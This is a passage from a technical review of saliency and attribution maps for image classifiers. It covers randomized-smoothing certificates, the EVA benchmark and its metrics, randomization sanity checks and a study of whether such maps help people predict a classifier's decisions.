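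The guarantees are poor partly because a computer can only estimate the average. With 50 copies of an image of 150,528 numbers, each estimate may be off by up to 0.395, at 95 per cent confidence in all the estimates at once. One score would then have to lead another by at least 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which cut the possible error to 0.031, but the guarantees remained poor.

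The heavy tail of gradient scores probably accounts for the rest. On the made-up map of 10,000 pixels, dividing by the largest score puts the 9,950 ordinary scores between 0 and 0.01, so they differ by less than the error of the estimates. Squaring the gradients stretches the tail further. For squared SmoothGrad, the best certificate covered 0.00023 of the top-ranked values, or about 7 out of 30,106.

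For each noisy copy of the image, Sparsified SmoothGrad sets a fixed share of the highest scores, such as the top 10 per cent, to 1 and the rest to 0, discarding their sizes. A pixel's average is the share of copies in which it ranked near the top. These averages can spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, even if one gradient is far larger than the rest.

### The guarantee on the top-ranked values

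Let $s_{(i)}$ be the $i$-th largest share in the map, and let $\rho$ be the largest distance the image may move. Levine and colleagues proved that at least $i$ of the top $M$ values stay in the top $M$ if

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_{(i)}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge s_{(2M-i)}$$

The factor 2 appears because the higher share can fall while the lower one rises.

The index $2M-i$ comes from a counting argument. With $M = 100$ and $i = 60$, the condition is that nothing ranked 140th or lower can overtake any of the first 60. If fewer than 60 of the old top 100 stayed, at least 41 newcomers would have replaced the others. Only 40 ranks lie between 101 and 140, so at least one newcomer would come from rank 141 or below. All of the first 60 would still beat that newcomer and so be in the new top 100, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than 60 stayed. The condition therefore guarantees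 that at least 60 of the old top 100 stay, but doesn't identify which ones.

The practical version also accounts for estimation error. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.03$, exact averages would certify that a value with a share of 0.9 ranks above any value with a share of up to 0.84. With 8,192 copies, this limit drops to 0.76. With 50 copies, it drops below zero, so the value can't be certified as ranking above any other.

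Another theorem limits how far a single value can fall in the ranking. Suppose a value is in the top 10 per cent in at least half of 8,192 noisy copies, a share of 0.5 or more. At the same noise level and distance, it stays ahead of every value with a share of 0.32 or less. Each copy sets exactly a tenth of the values to 1, so the shares average 0.1, and fewer than about 31 per cent of them can exceed 0.32. The value therefore stays within roughly the top 31 per cent.

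On ImageNet, Levine and colleagues certified ResNet-50 maps for 64 images, with $\rho = 0.03$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and $M$ equal to a fifth of all values. Sparsified SmoothGrad had much larger certificates than the unsparsified version. But the top fifths of two unrelated rankings would overlap by 20 per cent on average, so a certified overlap below that would guarantee less than chance usually gives.

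A map with a small certificate may still be stable under attack. When Levine and colleagues attacked maps of a CIFAR-10 network, squared SmoothGrad was about as stable as a relaxed version of the sparsified method, although squared SmoothGrad's certificates on ImageNet were practically zero. They also note that their certificates appear loose for the larger changes in these attacks.

Adversarial training is an alternative to smoothing. On MNIST, a network trained against attacks on its predictions had high-quality Saliency maps, but under attack only 58.5 per cent of the top quarter of values stayed in place, against 57.3 per cent for an ordinary network, so cleaner maps are not necessarily more stable. Training against attacks on the map itself raised the figure above 80 per cent, but gave no guarantee.

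### The relaxed variant and percentile clipping

Relaxed Sparsified SmoothGrad keeps some differences in size. With the settings Levine and colleagues used in their attack tests, each value $s_i$ at a noisy copy becomes

$$v_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_i < q_{90} \\ s_i / q_{99} & \text{if } q_{90} \le s_i < q_{99} \\ 1 & \text{if } s_i \ge q_{99} \end{cases}$$

where $q_{90}$ and $q_{99}$ are the 90th and 99th percentiles of the map. This closely resembles a heatmap clipped for display. The cap at the 99th percentile and the division by it are the same as in Smilkov and colleagues' rule, and the relaxed variant also blacks out the lowest 90 per cent.

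Without the cap, the certificates are again almost useless, but capping just the top 1 per cent makes them nearly as good as those of the fully sparsified version. On the made-up map, the 90th percentile is about 0.0905 and the 99th about 0.0995, so the relaxed variant's nonzero values all lie between 0.91 and 1, making it almost a map of zeros and ones.

The relaxed variant, however, caps each noisy map before averaging, whereas plotting software caps the average for display. The certificate therefore doesn't apply to a SmoothGrad heatmap like the one in the 2023 figure. That figure's SmoothGrad formula also averages signed values.

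Levine and colleagues cite clipping as a reason to certify ranks, since viewers rarely see the full sizes of the scores. This supports ignoring the sizes of the highest scores, but it is a weaker reason to ignore differences between scores below the cap, because a clipped heatmap still shows them.

### A vote for each pixel

An overlap certificate is one number for a whole image. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, object that such a number doesn't show which pixels are stable and that a few unstable pixels can distort it. Their method certifies each pixel separately:

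1. Make 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$.
2. Compute an attribution map for each copy, with any method.
3. In each map, set the highest-ranked K per cent of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0.
4. Count the ones and zeros at each pixel as votes.
5. Label the pixel "important" if the votes show that its share of ones over all possible noisy copies exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and "unimportant" if they show this for its share of zeros. Otherwise, abstain.

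When the attribution method is Saliency, applying the first three steps and then averaging produces a map much like the one from Sparsified SmoothGrad. The vote adds a certificate for each pixel.

The procedure comes from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which certified networks that assign a class to every pixel. The method can abstain on single pixels, because one unstable pixel could otherwise invalidate the guarantee for the whole image. It also corrects for testing many pixels at once, since some would otherwise pass by chance.

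Anani and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.75 and allow a 0.1 per cent chance of error. If the correction simply divides this chance among the 50,176 pixels, a pixel needs at least 96 votes out of 100 to certify that its true share exceeds 75 per cent. With $\tau = 0.95$, even a unanimous vote is not enough, because a pixel with a true share of exactly 95 per cent would get all 100 votes about 0.6 per cent of the time, which is more than the allowed error. In their experiment, the certification rates dropped to zero at that threshold.

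The certified radius follows from the limit on averages. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as the image moves by less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

For $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, this is 0.15 · 0.674, or about 0.10.

The printed theorem states that the label stays the same within this radius, which is slightly too strong. A pixel's true share of "important" votes can fall from 0.76 to about 0.52 when the image moves by 0.10. That is still a majority, but it is below 0.75, so a new test there would probably abstain. The certificate does rule out the majority changing from "important" to "unimportant".

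### How small the certified radius is

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388. A change of length 0.10 spread evenly over the image therefore moves each number by 0.10 / 388, or about 0.00026. One step of an 8-bit image, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1/255, or about 0.0039, which is 15 times as much. Levine and colleagues' distance of 0.03, spread the same way, moves each number by about a fiftieth of a step.

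Values in a saved 8-bit image change only in whole steps, so two such images cannot differ by a fifteenth of a step at every pixel. The radius of 0.10 allows a change of one step at about 650 of the 150,528 values, or a change of 25 steps at a single value.

These figures apply if pixel values range from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues state this common convention, but Anani and colleagues do not. Many ImageNet programs also divide the pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If Anani and colleagues added the noise after that step, the radius would be only about 0.023 on the 0-to-1 scale.

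The random changes of 8 levels in Ghorbani and colleagues' test have a length of about 12 on the 0-to-1 scale, roughly 120 times the certified radius. The certificates therefore don't protect maps against changes as large as those that first raised the concern. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, and most methods kept fewer certified pixels as the radius grew. Even a change of length 0.22, spread evenly over the image, shifts each pixel value by only about a seventh of a level.

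The noise used to produce the certificate is much larger than the change to the image that the certificate covers. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the noise typically moves a colour value by 38 of 255 levels, which a viewer can easily see. The certified map therefore summarises how the attribution method ranks pixels on noisy images.

### Which methods keep certified pixels

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five networks: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and a vision transformer. They chose 100 ImageNet images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence. The methods included the gradient, Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and five methods, such as Grad-CAM, that weight the activations of a late layer. They also included RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks and assigns more importance to areas that were visible when the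 class score was high.

The evaluation covers each method's map at the input pixels and at the last layer that still has a spatial layout. For ResNet-18 maps at the input pixels, the share of certified pixels was close to zero for the gradient, Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients. RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP.

Anani and colleagues attribute the poor results to the methods' dependence on the magnitude of the input. This could explain the results for Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients, which multiply by pixel values, but not for the plain gradient, which did as badly. It seems more likely that noise of this size moves the image across many linear pieces of the network, so the ranking of pixels by gradient changes with each noisy copy.

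RISE probably benefits from its coarse masks. It draws them on a 6 by 6 grid and then enlarges them smoothly, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores and single pixels seldom change rank on their own. For LRP, Anani and colleagues used the ε rule only in the fully connected layers, and in most convolutional layers they used a rule that uses only positive weights. Their LRP results can therefore differ from those for Gradient-Input, even though ε-LRP gives the same map as Gradient-Input when applied throughout a ReLU network.

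SmoothGrad and VarGrad were not among the 12 methods. Certifying them this way would take much more computation, because each of the 100 noisy copies would need its own SmoothGrad map. At 100 gradients per map, as in the 2023 figure, one image would need 10,000 gradients. Averaging should make the ranking steadier than the plain gradient's, but the study doesn't report by how much.

To test whether the certified pixels lie in the right place, Anani and colleagues combined four images of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and explained one class at a time. They measured the share of pixels certified as important that fell on the matching image, which would be 25 per cent if the pixels were spread evenly. At the pixels of ResNet-18, the plain gradient had the highest share among the backpropagation methods at the standard radius, ahead of LRP. So the few gradient pixels that pass the vote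 are often in the right image, though a share based on so few pixels is an unreliable estimate. Localisation at the pixels was poor on VGG-11, which, like VGG-16, lacks the shortcut connections of the ResNets.

The third test deletes the certified important pixels, starting with those that pass at the smallest K. For maps computed at the pixels, LRP and RISE caused the steepest initial drops in confidence. This comparison favours methods with many certified pixels, because a method with almost none leaves little to delete. Anani and colleagues conclude that LRP and RISE offer the best balance across the three tests. The stability and localisation results support this conclusion well, but the deletion test adds less support than it appears to.

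### Stable maps that mislead

This kind of certificate guarantees only that a smoothed ranking is stable. An edge filter that does not use the network could also have many certified pixels, and a map that always highlights the centre of the image would have every pixel certified.

Anani and colleagues found that the plain gradient at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18 produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. It had one of the highest certification rates in the study, but its certified pixels located the right image no better than chance. Removing those pixels still lowered the network's confidence sharply, which Anani and colleagues attribute to damage from the grid pattern itself.

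The certification rate can also be high for a map with no information, because it counts pixels certified as unimportant. If a method ranks the pixels at random and K is 10, each pixel falls outside the top tenth in 90 per cent of the copies, above the 75 per cent threshold. With enough copies, nearly every pixel would be certified as unimportant. This cannot happen at K = 50, where each pixel's votes would split evenly.

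In the three-pixel example, the certificate can be correct while the label is misleading. The class score is $2\min(x_1, 0.5) + 0.5\,x_2 + x_3^2$, the picture is (1, 0, 1) and $\sigma$ is 0.15. The table gives the labels for exact vote shares with $\tau = 0.75$.

| Method and number of top pixels | Pixel 1 (saturated) | Pixel 2 (black) | Pixel 3 (curved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, top 1 | unimportant | unimportant | important |
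| Saliency, top 2 | unimportant | important | important |
| Integrated Gradients, top 1 | abstain | unimportant | abstain |
| Integrated Gradients, top 2 | important | unimportant | important |

Noise darkens pixel 1 below 0.5 in only about 1 of 2,300 copies, so its gradient is almost always zero. The vote therefore certifies the pixel as unimportant under Saliency, even though turning it black would halve the class score. Adding more copies would only make this label more certain.

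Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives pixels 1 and 3 equal attributions in the original picture. Pixel 3 ranks first in half of the noisy copies and pixel 1 in the other half, so the vote abstains on both when only the top pixel counts as important. When the top two count, the vote certifies both. An abstention can therefore reflect a tie at the cutoff rather than uncertainty about whether the pixels matter.

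## Gradient maps and certified explanations side by side

In the 2023 figure, Fel and colleagues show ImageNet photographs with maps that the methods in their benchmark produced for VGG-16. Besides EVA and the five gradient methods, the benchmark includes Occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture at a time, and RISE, which covers random parts of it. It also includes Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which weight the activations of the last convolutional layer, and Greedy-AS, which uses adversarial attacks to search for the pixels that need the least alteration to change the class. Fel and colleagues conclude that EVA's maps are less noisy than those of the gradient methods and Greedy-AS, and more localised than those of Grad-CAM and RISE.

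### Unequal conditions in the figure

EVA gives one score to each cell of a 12 by 12 grid, and each cell covers about 19 by 19 pixels at VGG-16's input size. A gradient map has one score per pixel, or 50,176 in total. If speckle were independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over the roughly 350 pixels in a cell would reduce it by a factor of √350, or about 19. Neighbouring pixels are not fully independent, so the real reduction would be smaller, but a Saliency map averaged over the same cells would probably look much cleaner. The benchmark doesn't include such a map, so readers of the figure can't separate the effect of EVA's bounds from the effect of its grid.

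The comparison with Grad-CAM is fairer because the two methods compute similar numbers of scores. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 positions, slightly more than the number of cells EVA uses. The number of scores therefore doesn't explain why EVA's maps are more localised, but enlarging a Grad-CAM map by interpolation may spread its bright areas.

Fel and colleagues clipped only the five gradient maps, most likely at the 2nd and 98th percentiles. Clipping makes the background speckle more visible, but without it the maps might show only a few bright dots, so it isn't clear whether clipping favours the gradient maps or EVA. Clipping EVA's 144 scores in the same way would lower about three of the highest and raise about three of the lowest, which would change its map little.

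According to the benchmark table's caption, EVA is the only method guaranteed to have searched the whole set of perturbations. That is true of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results in the table, but not of the ImageNet results or the maps in the figure, which come from the partly sampled hybrid version.

Gradient maps also measure importance by the effect on a single class score, while EVA measures it by the lead that another class could gain over the predicted one. Suppose that brighter grass raises the scores for "dog" and "wolf" equally. Saliency marks the grass as important for "dog". If "wolf" is the strongest rival, EVA with exact overlaps would give the grass an importance score of zero, because the grass never changes the lead. But EVA bounds the two class scores separately, so the grass can still get a positive importance score.

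Saliency describes an infinitesimal change, while EVA allows changes of up to ε at each pixel. Fel and colleagues set ε to 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 5 for ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and span about 255 levels in ImageNet, as is common, each pixel could change by up to half the range in MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 2 per cent of it in ImageNet. EVA maps for MNIST and CIFAR-10 would then reflect much larger relative changes than those for ImageNet.

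Ordinary EVA maps are unsigned, but Fel and colleagues also made signed ones for MNIST. They chose a target class, such as "9" for a handwritten 4, and computed EVA twice, once with changes that only brighten pixels and once with changes that only darken them. Subtracting one map from the other shows where adding or removing part of a stroke would most move the prediction toward the target class. The 2023 figure doesn't use these signed maps.

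### The four metrics

Fel and colleagues used the four metrics from their comparison of different bounds. Deletion replaces pixels with random values in order of rank, and Insertion restores them in the same order. Both measure the area under the curve of the class probability, so lower is better for Deletion and higher is better for Insertion. μFidelity correlates the drop in probability with the total score of random sets of pixels, so higher is better. Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> finds the size of the smallest change to the $k$ highest-ranked pixels that alters the decision, then takes the area under the curve of these sizes as $k$ increases, so lower is better.

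Deletion, Insertion and Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> use only the order of the scores, so squaring a map of positive scores doesn't change their results. μFidelity also uses the magnitudes and any signs. VarGrad and a map of the standard deviation would therefore tie on those three metrics but could differ on μFidelity.

Fel and colleagues drew the replacement values at random between 0 and 1 because replacing pixels with a fixed colour underestimates the importance of pixels that already have that colour. But if their ImageNet pixels span about 255 levels, values between 0 and 1 are all nearly the same colour, and the problem returns unless they rescaled the values.

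The three-pixel example, with the class score $2\min(x_1, 0.5) + 0.5\,x_2 + x_3^2$ and the picture (1, 0, 1), shows how the metrics can give conflicting results. For simplicity, the table uses the class score instead of a probability, black as the replacement colour, and single pixels as the sets for μFidelity. For Robustness-S<sub>r</sub>, the other class has a constant score of 1.5, distance is the largest change at any pixel, and the result is the average of the three distances.

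| Method | Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) | Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| EVA, exact, radius 0.2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VarGrad, σ = 0.2 | 3, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1, 3, 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

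Integrated Gradients is best or tied for best on the first three metrics, which measure the effect of removing a pixel. It does worst on Robustness-S<sub>r</sub>, which measures sensitivity to small changes, because the saturated pixel 1 has to darken by 0.75 before it alone changes the decision, while pixel 3 has to darken by only 0.29. (Pixels 1 and 3 tie under Integrated Gradients, and putting pixel 3 first would give 0.27.) Saliency and EVA do better on this metric. A method's score therefore depends partly on whether the method and the metric use the same definition of importance.

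### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table shows the five gradient methods, Greedy-AS and EVA. Each score is an average over 500 pictures.

| Method | MNIST: Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity | Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> | CIFAR-10: Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity | Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.378 | 0.071 | 0.171 | 0.172 | −0.021 | 0.026 |
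| Gradient-Input | 0.222 | 0.611 | 0.107 | 0.074 | 0.200 | 0.143 | −0.018 | 0.095 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.209 | 0.615 | 0.108 | 0.074 | 0.194 | 0.171 | −0.016 | 0.154 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.185 | 0.621 | 0.331 | 0.070 | 0.174 | 0.181 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| VarGrad | 0.207 | 0.555 | 0.216 | 0.077 | 0.183 | 0.211 | −0.012 | 0.193 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.110 | 0.061 | 0.205 | 0.264 | −0.003 | 0.013 |
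| EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.352 | 0.025 |

On MNIST, EVA has the best Deletion, Insertion and μFidelity scores of all the methods. Its Deletion score is less than half that of SmoothGrad, which comes second. The MNIST results are the paper's strongest evidence for EVA, because the network is small enough for verified bounds throughout. The grid also matters less here, since a cell in a 28 by 28 picture covers only about five pixels. EVA took 1.29 seconds to produce 500 explanations, and SmoothGrad took 1.91.

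Greedy-AS has the best Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> on both datasets. Fel and colleagues point out that it uses the same adversarial attack as the metric, which gives it an advantage. EVA leads Saliency on this metric by only 0.002 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10, and the table gives no margins of error.

EVA's clearest lead on CIFAR-10 is in μFidelity, where RISE comes second with 0.157. Four of the five gradient methods have slightly negative values, so the sums of their scores barely correlate with the drop in probability. On Insertion, Grad-CAM++ leads with 0.326, and Occlusion ties with EVA.

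### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet results come from VGG-16 and the hybrid version of EVA, as in the figure. The last column gives the time for 100 explanations.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) | Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.057 | 0.126 | 0.035 | 0.769 | 0.36 |
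| Gradient-Input | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.814 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.023 | 0.813 | 8.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.809 | 9.63 |
| VarGrad | 0.098 | 0.201 | 0.021 | 0.787 | 9.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.100 | 0.266 | 0.026 | 0.821 | 4.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.073 | 0.232 | 0.036 | 0.817 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.074 | 0.285 | 0.054 | 0.800 | 0.19 |
| RISE | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.154 | 0.818 | 1,215 |
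| Greedy-AS | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.612 | 180,056 |
| EVA | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.048 | 0.758 | 6,454 |

Fel and colleagues write that EVA scores high on all the metrics. In the table, it has the best Insertion score, 0.004 ahead of Grad-CAM++, and the second-best Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> score, but it is fifth on Deletion, behind every gradient method except VarGrad. They also rank EVA second on μFidelity in the text, but it is third in the table, behind RISE and Grad-CAM++. They write that SmoothGrad does well on all the fidelity metrics. It has the best Deletion score in the table, but its Insertion score is low and its μFidelity score is the lowest of all eleven methods.

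An EVA explanation takes about 65 seconds, roughly 18,000 times as long as a Saliency map, while Grad-CAM++ takes 0.002 seconds. Grad-CAM++ nearly matches EVA on Insertion and Deletion and slightly beats it on μFidelity. EVA has a sizeable advantage over Grad-CAM++ only on Robustness-S<sub>r</sub>.

The scores in the table largely correlate with the resolution of the maps. Methods that score single pixels have the four best Deletion scores, and methods that score regions have the five best Insertion scores. Region methods may do better on Insertion because restoring a whole patch shows the network an object, while restoring isolated pixels on a background of random values doesn't. Pixel methods may do better on Deletion because replacing scattered pixels can disrupt a photograph's texture everywhere at once. VarGrad, whose highest scores tend to form compact regions, behaves more like the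 region methods on both metrics. Greedy-AS is an exception because it does poorly on both.

Averaging the Saliency scores over EVA's grid before running the metrics would test this explanation. If Insertion rose to nearly 0.29, the grid would explain the difference in scores.

### Sampling in place of verification

On MNIST, EVA with verified bounds did better overall than the version that only samples random images from the perturbation ball. The CIFAR-10 results are less clear, perhaps because Fel and colleagues could use only two of the three kinds of bounds there.

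| CIFAR-10 | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity | Robustness-S<sub>r</sub> | Seconds for 100 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA with verified bounds | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.352 | 0.025 | 12.7 |
| EVA with random samples | 0.184 | 0.270 | 0.397 | 0.022 | 186.6 |

Each version wins on two metrics. Both have a far higher μFidelity than any other method in the benchmark, so that advantage probably comes from measuring the overlap on a grid rather than from verification. Verification makes the method faster because it needs no repeated runs on random pictures. Fel and colleagues call the sampled version a very good alternative and object mainly to its lack of a guarantee.

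A second variant, Greedy-AO, uses the greedy search and adversarial attacks of Greedy-AS but measures the overlap instead of the distance to the nearest adversarial picture. On ImageNet, it scored 0.752 on Robustness-S<sub>r</sub>, slightly better than EVA, but only 0.050 on Insertion. Measuring the overlap is therefore not enough for a high Insertion score.

The published ImageNet results don't include the version based on samples alone. That version would be the most useful comparison for the figure, because the hybrid version already relies mostly on samples.

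### Whether the metrics agree

If Deletion and Insertion both measured faithfulness, they should rank the methods similarly. They do on MNIST, where the rank correlation across nine methods is 0.85. Across the eleven methods tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the correlations are −0.38 and −0.31. The exact values mean little because few methods were tested and several are closely related, but the two metrics tend to favor different methods for photographs.

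On ImageNet, the rank correlation is about 0.74 between Insertion and μFidelity but only 0.11 between Deletion and Robustness-S<sub>r</sub>. An average of these four metrics would therefore depend heavily on the choice of metrics.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar conflict between two kinds of test, using three ImageNet networks and 1,000 pictures. One test replaced the 30 regions with the highest average scores with blurred copies and measured the drop in the network's output. Several variants of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients, as did guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the backward pass. Guided backpropagation and LRP did poorly on the other test, which replaces the network's weights with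 random ones.

### Maps of networks with random weights

The test with random weights comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, and checks whether a convincing map depends on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the class scores down to the pixels, and compared the resulting maps with the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network has learned.

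"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, starting from the top layers. The plain gradient map changed, but the guided backpropagation map stayed much the same even after all the weights were random. For Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random if the maps kept their positive and negative signs, but stayed high if absolute values were used. With absolute values, the outline of a bird remained visible after many steps.

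In a second test, they shuffled all the labels in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and trained networks on the result. The networks memorised the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. The Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in their signs and still showed the object, so an analyst could easily mistake them for maps of a working network.

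The outline remains because both methods multiply by the picture. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied pictures by random vectors and found that the picture's structure dominated the product, especially when most of the picture was black.

A plain gradient can trace outlines even in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter, followed by ReLUs whose outputs are summed over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge appears in the map whatever the filter's weights are.

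If the Integrated Gradients map in the 2023 figure shows absolute values, which is unclear from the caption, a network with random weights would probably produce part of any visible outline too. Fel and colleagues cite the randomization tests but don't report running them on EVA, so we can't tell whether its maps would look just as clean for a random network.

### How much depends on the signs

The dispute about signs began with a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that networks with random and trained weights gave similar explanations. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that for Integrated Gradients this result came from taking absolute values and counting black pixels in the analysis. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaced the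 workshop paper, reports correlations both with and without signs.

The problem with black pixels is easy to calculate. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero for any network. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is black and the absolute scores of the others are random and unrelated in the two maps. The black pixels tie at the bottom of both rankings, and the rank correlation is

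$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

For $p = 0.5$ this is 0.86. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black, which gives 0.98. Two maps that share only the black background would therefore look almost identical by this measure.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped as soon as the output layer was randomized and then levelled off at about 0.4. They got nearly the same value, 0.424, by multiplying the picture by two unrelated random vectors and comparing the absolute values. So the remaining similarity comes from the picture's brightness. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

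They also noticed that the total of the scores approached zero as the network became random, because the difference between the class scores at the picture and the baseline disappeared. A heatmap with its own colour scale hides this clear sign that the network has learned nothing.

Sundararajan and Taly tested only Integrated Gradients on MNIST and didn't claim it is trustworthy. The practical warning still applies despite their reply, since many published maps show absolute values. Researchers also still use absolute values in measurements. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the randomization test on a new image classifier and reported an absolute rank correlation.

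### Objections to the randomization tests

The result also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A map of a random network may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and a map of a trained network should highlight it too, so we can learn little about the method from their similarity.

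To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks with a known answer. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST digits and trained one network to recognise the shape and another the digit. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the class. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones. Guided backpropagation therefore passes on these tasks, though they judged this from example maps. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

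Binder and colleagues object that the test rewards noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If the scores are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the maps count as very different, which is the best possible result. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore pass with top marks. The speckle in a gradient map helps it in the same way.

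Randomizing the top layers also leaves much of the network intact, and the lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the picture and hardly at all to others. Binder and colleagues proved for a single unit that strong activations usually keep a larger influence than weak ones, even with random weights. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of equal size, the weaker group has about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more, according to their theorem. Randomizing one late layer of a ResNet-34 left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, because the shortcut connections bypass that layer. A faithful map should therefore also stay similar to the original map.

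Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing the weights should change an explanation. They recommend using the randomization test only to detect whether a method responds to the weights, not to rank methods that do. This seems right, and it limits what the test can add to the 2023 comparison. Noisy maps tend to score better on the test, while viewers tend to prefer smooth ones, and neither tendency has much to do with faithfulness.

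### Whether the maps help people

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured whether maps help people predict what a classifier will do. Three of the four researchers also worked on EVA, but the study included neither EVA nor VarGrad.

The experiment used three tasks and 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three sessions, participants saw five pictures with the classifier's decisions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's decisions on seven new pictures without maps. A control group saw maps, computed without the classifier, that highlight conspicuous parts of a picture. The utility score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped.

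| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Grad-CAM helped most, and Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant improvements. In the second, the classifier separated two plant families by details of their leaves, such as veins and edges, and the significant improvements came from Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. A coarse map may be able to show a snowy background but not a leaf vein. If so, EVA's grid would help with tasks like the first and hinder with tasks like the second.

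No method helped in the third task, which used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. The study had about 30 people per group, so it could have missed a small benefit, but no map gave a score above 1.

Colin and colleagues compared the utility scores with the methods' Deletion scores. They found at most a weak relation, possibly a negative one, since some of the methods that did best on Deletion helped people least. They also measured each map's simplicity by how well it compresses as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were clearly more useful in only one of the two tasks where maps helped.

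Colin and colleagues' explanation is that a map shows where the classifier's evidence is but not what it consists of. Two foxes have similar ears, and the viewer can't tell from a highlighted ear whether its shape, colour or size determined the classification. Consistent with this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The comparison covers only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could be responsible. An EVA map also shows only where the evidence is, and verified bounds would not show what it consists of.
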